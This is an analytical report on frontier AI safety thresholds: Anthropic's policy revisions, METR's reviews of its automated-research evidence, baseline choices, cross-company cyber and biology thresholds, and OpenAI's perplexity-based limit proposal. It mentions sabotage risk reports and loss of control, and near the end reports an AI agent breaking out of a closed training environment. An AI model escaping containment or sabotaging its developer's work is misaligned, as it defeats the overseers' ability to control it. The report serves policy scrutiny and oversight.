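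Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping the pause. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some people had also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment was binding, when an escape clause in version 2.0 already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest account of the constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep in practice. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

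### Asking the staff

Anthropic at first used automated tests to show that its models were below the threshold, but the models' scores eventually became too high to rule out that they had reached it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored so high that the test could no longer distinguish between strong models.

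Anthropic turned to its own staff for evidence. A critic quoted in the forum thread *Wunan's Shortform* complained that Anthropic had described all its AI research tests as close to saturation in one system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). In the same card, heavy users of the model estimated that it sped up their work by a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. The critic saw very little in the card to rule out an imminent acceleration. Someone replying in the thread did not believe the numbers, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

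By February 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out AI R&D-4 required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. As a precaution, it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage Anthropic's work, which it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

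Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the surrounding software, be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). After seeing the survey questions and other unpublished material, METR concluded that the risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

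The most damaging problem was that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could do the job would have to give the same answer as one who thought the chance was one in a thousand. Even a unanimous vote for the lowest answer would have been compatible with a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

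The vote was also not unanimous at first, as five of the 16 chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people who had given the lowest answer, so it would not have learned whether any of them had misread the question in the other direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

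One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

The framing may have pushed answers downwards as well. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the AI Safety Level, or tier of safeguards, that a positive finding could trigger. It told employees that their answers would be a main input to the decision, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might anchor people to low answers. It rated the framing and the small sample as minor issues and the coarse answers as a significant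 one. It also doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately, given its own controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

Anthropic's argument had a flaw that even a perfect survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had reasoned that a model unable to replace a junior researcher could not fully automate research, and that the risk was therefore low. METR pointed out that progress might become dramatically faster without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. By the time METR wrote this, Anthropic had changed its threshold from replacing a junior researcher to accelerating progress, but the survey had asked about the old threshold.

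METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Based on the original report alone, METR would "likely disagree" with the conclusion. Anthropic could be right to rule out the risk even though its report did not show this, but a reader with only that report could not have known whether it was right.

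Anthropic could have vetoed the review under its agreement with METR, but it let METR publish without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and restoring the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements, so it wrote a second version of the review that took these corrections into account. METR's objections to the survey's answer options and to the reasoning remained in both versions, because the corrections changed only how the report described the survey.

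### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

After version 3.1, the threshold depended on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, rather than on whether a model could do somebody's job. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

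With the threshold at exactly two, one of those phrases would rule out a crossing and the other would leave the question open. An estimate of 1.97, with any realistic margin of error, is compatible with values above and below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

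In September, Anthropic published another estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, putting the speed-up at least at 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That was more than some outside experts had expected for the whole year, but the true figure could still be above or below 2. According to Cotra, employees informally reported a much larger speed-up of about 12 times with Anthropic's internal models. These figures need not conflict, because researchers may have to work around ten times as fast for overall progress to double, as the earlier arithmetic showed. However, METR had distrusted this kind of self-reported evidence in the spring.

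METR's own investigation was much more ambitious than its review of the survey. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They saw data on training methods, computing, headcount and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

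METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

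That interval includes 2, so whether the threshold has been met depends on where the burden of proof lies. If Anthropic must declare the threshold met only when the whole interval lies above 2, it has not been met. If Anthropic must act unless it can rule the threshold out, it must act, because the interval extends to 2.8. The policy does not specify which standard applies. The second seems better, because the threshold is meant to get safeguards in place before anyone is sure they are necessary.

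Readers could follow this calculation but not the rest of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This explanation is credible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would interest its rivals. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for the strongest evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

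The agreement did include one useful protection, which let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and also wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings.

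### How the baseline changes the verdict

A threshold based on a rate of progress needs an index of progress, a baseline period and a test period. The speed-up is the index's growth per year in the test period divided by its growth per year in the baseline period. The threshold is met if the speed-up is at least 2, so the choice of baseline period alone can determine whether it is met.

This example uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which AECI is based. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a score of 128.80 for an OpenAI model released on 13 May 2024, 134.29 for Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and 135.80 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February 2025. Each was among the best models of its type at the time. The index rose by 5.49 points in the 162 days between the first two dates, or 12.4 points a year (5.49 × 365 / 162), and by 1.51 points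 in the 106 days between the last two, or 5.2 points a year. Suppose the index rises by 20 points in a later test year.

| Baseline period | Points per year | Needed to double | Speed-up at 20 points | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2024 | 12.4 | 24.7 | 1.6 | No |
| May 2024 to February 2025 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 | Yes |

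Every row uses the same models and test year. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would choose the first baseline, and a critic who wanted to prove that the developer had crossed it would choose the last.

These periods are too short for a serious policy, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 129.85 to 138.73 for the October model, so even if the May score were exact, the first baseline could be anywhere from 2.4 to 22.4 points a year. Longer periods reduce this problem, so Anthropic's requirement of three model generations is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as a generation. In 2024 Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four months apart. They could count as one generation or two, and Epoch AI scores the second more than four points above the first.

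METR's estimates also changed with its method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 in a system card for one of its smaller Haiku models, and rose to 1.9 when the newer internal models were added. An outsider limited to released models would therefore have had weaker evidence of acceleration than Anthropic.

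Even the accounts of METR's main result use different baselines. METR compared the recent rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani wrote that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, while Cotra compared the latest twelve months with the twelve before. All three are reasonable summaries for a general reader, but moving one end of the baseline by a few months changed the answer in the table above.

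The years that Anthropic deleted in version 3.1 also matter because reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that their scores had risen roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. Measured against 2018 to 2024, progress might have doubled because of this one invention, with people still doing nearly all the research. The "fastest rate" clause in version 3.4 guards against mistaking that kind of speed-up for the effect of automated research, since the first years of reasoning models can count towards the baseline. But they can count only if AI was not yet contributing significantly to research, and the policy does not define "significantly". If the baseline ends later, its rate of progress is likely to be faster, which makes the threshold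 harder to reach.

Finding the cause of an acceleration is even harder than measuring it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of that jump, considers whether Anthropic had simply used more computing power to build a larger model, in which case progress might slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's own index compared with Epoch AI's. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI, but according to Cotra its reasons are among the redacted passages, so the public can check the size of the speed-up much better than its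 cause.

### Met in advance

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Cotra compared the public version with Anthropic's policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra argued that progress was about twice as fast as before, that AI was plausibly responsible for most of the increase, and that version 3.4 of the policy requires only that this be "plausible". A sceptic could reply that METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 is not necessarily Anthropic's fastest three generations, and that the central estimate of 1.9 is slightly less than 2.

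Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Early in November, it stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic amended the prospectus the next day to report that it had determined that "we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this determination on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

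Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this, since Anthropic may "observe or expect" a doubling. The 2025 wording would have left less room for two answers, because it applied to whether a particular model could do a junior researcher's job.

Acting on an expectation makes sense for a safety policy, which would be of little use if it took effect only after the acceleration had happened. But doing so turned a claim about the present into a forecast. Anthropic could have made this forecast checkable by publishing its baseline and the AECI score it expected its models to reach by a given date, but the passage Zinner quotes includes neither.

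## Comparing thresholds across companies

METR judged Anthropic's progress against Anthropic's own definition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written different definitions, so the same test results could require one company to act but not another. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and tried to convert them into common units. They want a minimum that every company would measure the same way, because a company with a weak or uncheckable threshold puts pressure on its competitors to match it.

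### Three companies on cyberattacks

The policies differ most clearly on cyberattacks. The paper appeared in July 2026 and quotes versions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies that the companies had already replaced, but the newer versions do not change the comparison. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

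| Threshold | Date of text | What crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025, restated September 2026 | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
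| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | April 2026 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | A documented safety argument and internal approval before outside release |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | No cyber threshold | Nothing under this policy |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on its generally available models that "block most cyber work", with exemptions for vetted security professionals. But no threshold in the policy requires Anthropic to keep these safeguards, and outsiders have nothing to check them against.

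OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm it would add. A model that automates a complicated attack might reach OpenAI's High threshold but add too little harm to reach Google DeepMind's, if criminals already carry out that attack cheaply with existing software. Conversely, a model that gave slight help to a very large number of criminals could add enough harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold but not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, because it couldn't break into a hardened system by itself. Anterola and colleagues think that High and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly similar dangers, so a common minimum is feasible at that level. Critical has no equivalent at the other two companies.

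Measuring added harm also requires a baseline. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's wording doesn't specify a baseline. When deciding whether to approve a release, however, Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is as capable and has few safeguards. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each use this argument by pointing to the other's model.

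OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much judgement a capability threshold can still require. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI tightened its monitoring at once. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

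The threshold requires "many" such systems, but the published account describes one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI does not explain how many would be enough. OpenAI read the word cautiously and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A company that wanted to avoid the delay could have read "many" more strictly and reached the opposite verdict from the same tests. The decision is also internal, since a group of OpenAI's own leaders oversees the framework. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google DeepMind's framework likewise "still relies on internal judgment". OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, but it judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its safeguards were later disputed in California.

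### From capability to expected harm

Astra's test results cannot settle whether it would cross Google DeepMind's threshold. Someone would have to estimate how many attackers would use it, how much more often they would succeed, and what each success would cost. Anterola and colleagues do this with a standard formula from risk analysis. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h

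where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The harm that a model adds is the total with the model minus the total without it.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected annual harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million. If an AI system raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $150 million, so the system adds $50 million a year. If it also makes attacks so cheap that the number of attempts doubles, the expected harm is 2,000 × 0.03 × $5 million, or $300 million, which is $200 million a year more than without the system.

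An attack usually has several stages, all of which must succeed, so the paper multiplies their probabilities. Raising the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 75% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds by half, for example from 2% to 3%. A model can therefore add a good deal of harm by helping with one stage, even if it would fail a test that required it to complete the attack alone.

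The paper also multiplies the added harm by an exposure factor, which depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a public service and below 1 when access is restricted to vetted customers. It can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model, because users can then remove the safeguards. With a factor of 0.1, the $50 million in the example becomes $5 million, so the same model could be unacceptable as a public service but acceptable for a few vetted customers. Google DeepMind instead applies its threshold to the model without safeguards, then takes account of safeguards and the scale of release.

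Of the paper's main numbers, only the world's annual harm from cybercrime, about $500 billion, has much outside evidence behind it. The figure comes from a 2026 estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on security spending. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, so a calculation based on reported crime alone would start from a total about thirty times smaller.

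The paper has to assume nearly everything else, including how the $500 billion divides among types of attack, how many attempts attackers make, how often they succeed, how far AI changes these figures, and how much each kind of restricted access reduces exposure. It describes these values as illustrative, ideally to be replaced with structured expert estimates, incident records and audits.

They compare the results with $1 billion, a threshold from California and New York laws that define catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than $1 billion of damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. On their central assumptions, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion a year (1 / 0.015). The result is proportional to the $500 billion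 total, so the ends of the confidence interval give about $13 billion and $133 billion. Unrestricted public access exceeds the benchmark in every case, but the permitted exposure ranges from 7.5% down to 0.75%, and a vetting scheme could easily meet the looser limit and fail the stricter one. Varying the total also doesn't test the assumed success rates.

The benchmark does not quite match the law either, as the paper acknowledges. California's figure applies to a single incident, while the paper's adds up a year of attacks. A thousand separate attacks in a year, costing $5 million each, would total five times the paper's benchmark, but none would come near the legal threshold.

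### A minimum that does not depend on dollars

Under the proposed minimum, which is not based on these sums, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network even once. The test would fix the software around the model and set a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The budget has to be fixed because models get further as it grows, with no sign yet of levelling off. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

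Another laboratory could repeat this test, which makes it far easier to check than "severe scale". However, its verdict can depend on one lucky attempt. The paper tries to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method it names, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in 50. The paper would have evaluators register the number in advance, but a common minimum would need to set the same number for everyone. Otherwise, developers could make the threshold harder to reach by registering fewer attempts.

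The paper sets the pass mark at zero because any other figure, such as 5%, would need defending. It also proposes higher levels, one for finding and exploiting real flaws and another for complete intrusions into hardened targets. These now matter more because models had passed the lowest level before the paper was published. Auditors could already run the capability tests, but no body can yet compel a company to take part or impose consequences for missing the common minimum. Claims about restricted access would be harder to check, because auditors would need records of how often vetting admits the wrong people and how often users evade monitoring.

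### A near miss in biology

Anthropic's biological thresholds are also worded in general terms, such as whether a system can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. But for its uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, Anthropic decided in advance to treat a 2× improvement as a warning signal. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82× and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97×. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and a later model tested as slightly less helpful.

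Read literally, 1.97 is less than 2 and did not trigger the signal. But suppose that people without the model averaged 30 points out of 100 and people with it averaged 59, each with a standard error of 4 points. The ratio would be 1.97, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.6, so the trial would be almost as compatible with a true uplift above 2 as with one below it. These averages and errors are invented, and the real interval may have been narrower, but without an interval a reader cannot tell how likely it is that the true uplift exceeded 2.

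The later result may mean that the newer model was less helpful, perhaps because it refused more requests. But the participants may also have differed, or chance may have moved the score by more than the 0.03 that separated Opus 4.5 from the threshold.

A ratio also depends on how well people do without help. If they average 55 out of 100, no model can double their score, however dangerous it is. If they average 5, a rise to 10 doubles it. A developer could therefore make the signal harder to trigger by choosing an easier task or more skilled participants. An operational definition would have to specify the task and the participants' skill level as well as the ratio.

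The policy should specify in advance what happens after a near miss. As with METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, the verdict depends on the burden of proof. Here the burden also affects how large a trial a developer will run, because small trials produce wide intervals. A developer that had to rule out a doubling to avoid the safeguards would need to pay for a larger trial, whereas one that had to apply them only after a doubling was proven could avoid them by recruiting fewer people. Google DeepMind takes a different precaution, setting "alert thresholds" below its main ones to give warning before a model reaches them. But it may move an alert threshold if it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold, so this protection also depends on the company's judgement.

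Even a perfect uplift trial would help with only one of the three inputs to the expected-harm formula. It might help estimate how much a model raises the chance of success, although doubling a test score need not double the chance of causing harm. It would not measure the other two inputs, how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Surveys and police records can provide rough totals for cybercrime, but biological attacks are too rare for this. If the highest plausible value for each input is ten times the lowest, the highest estimate of harm is a thousand times the lowest. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a numerical minimum in biology, and they use their method only to identify what evidence is missing.

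### A common rate of progress

For automated AI research, the paper proposes measuring the pace of AI progress instead of expected harm. Such research has no single route to harm, but it could worsen many other risks, including concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. An evaluator would choose a measure of progress, establish the normal trend, and then determine whether a new model breaks it.

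They argue that this minimum already covers the language of all three companies. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research is close to the minimum, since it requires a model to have helped cause progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". But it gives no figure, whereas Anthropic's specifies a doubling. It also applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate development, so unlike Anthropic's, it can take effect only after the acceleration has begun. Google DeepMind's higher threshold is a model that could, at about the same cost, do the work of any of its teams that improve AI capabilities. Anthropic's equivalent covers its whole research staff and allows a higher cost.

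A shared measure and baseline would make the companies' verdicts comparable, though they would not show whether AI caused an acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October, a month before Anthropic declared its own threshold met. Anthropic may have been moving faster, or the companies may have been measuring different things.

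### Grading the policies

Thresholds are only one part of a safety framework. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' whole policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The standard they used adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and SaferAI, where they did the work, had helped to develop it. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and for governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could challenge the scores.

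Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of their shortfall by making commitments that at least one competitor had already made. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis, the corresponding figures were 39% and 17%, which suggests that no company had worked out how to do this part well.

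Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted a probability and a severity, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached. They also wanted paired thresholds, in which a given level of danger requires a given strength of safeguard. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept them.

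The grades favour specific promises over effective protection. The study acknowledges that it checks whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that companies may not do what they have written down. Anthropic's blocking of most cyber work would therefore count for little without a written commitment, while a company could gain marks for an exact threshold that its filters did nothing to enforce. This is a reasonable way to grade whether companies can be held to their policies, the study's main concern, but Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean it was about twice as safe as the median company.

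The scores also go out of date quickly. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic replaced the policy that had earned the top grade and dropped its implied promise to pause. The graders' standard calls for such a promise, so the change would presumably have lowered Anthropic's score. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would have kept the promise, but a grade based on the written policy cannot take that into account.

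## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum that every company would measure in the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by pretraining loss and suggested basing a shared limit on it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and AI developers already calculate it for their own research. Anthropic replied twelve days later with evidence that two models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability.

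### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

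L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, because ln 1 = 0. Suppose the test text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77.

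Perplexity is e^L, about 2.2 in this example, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. OpenAI published losses without stating the base of the logarithm, as 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) points out. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.986 is a perplexity of about 2.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is about 2.1. With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would be about 2.0 and 1.7, so a binding limit would have to state the base.

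Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 could in principle compress the test text to about 1.4 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra to about 1.1.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. Excluding the code from training guards against contamination, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the code is internal. Pachocki published the results for released models and one internal model, and labelled some of them with a capability. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

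| Date | Model | Loss | Perplexity | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | |
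| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 | Practical programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
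| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | |

OpenAI attached these labels after it had seen what the models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. His forecast would be hard to prove wrong because it gives a range of loss but names no specific capability.

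Models could reach that range soon. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.020 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but by 0.127 in the 11 months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The internal model's loss is 0.032 above the top of the range, and GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor by more than that in two months. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only part of it to automation.

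Pachocki proposes that by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, the leading developers should have agreed on how to evaluate such models, how to look for holes in the arguments that they are safe, and what to disclose. He also proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He did not set the first limit. New capabilities may appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, so a cautious limit might well be higher.

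On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Constantin mentions no timetable either.

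A limit relative to people also needs a human score, and the published losses are all for models. Unlike an IQ score, which ranks a person against other people, a loss of 0.76 describes only how well a model predicts a particular body of code.

Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the later essay, dismissed the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the principles as drafted, because neither essay contains a number a company could exceed, so a company could endorse both and change nothing. But OpenAI did give up some secrecy, since its competitors can now see how fast its pretraining is improving. Altman and Brockman also say that the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, when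 an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment.

### Why use loss at all

The usual alternatives to pretraining loss are benchmarks and training computation. Benchmarks go out of date, because models from 2020 would fail nearly all of today's tests and today's models get nearly full marks on tests from 2020. Loss on a fixed text can be used to compare models from both periods. Limits on computation don't account for improvements in efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Cotra called it "a natural metric" for many possible limits.

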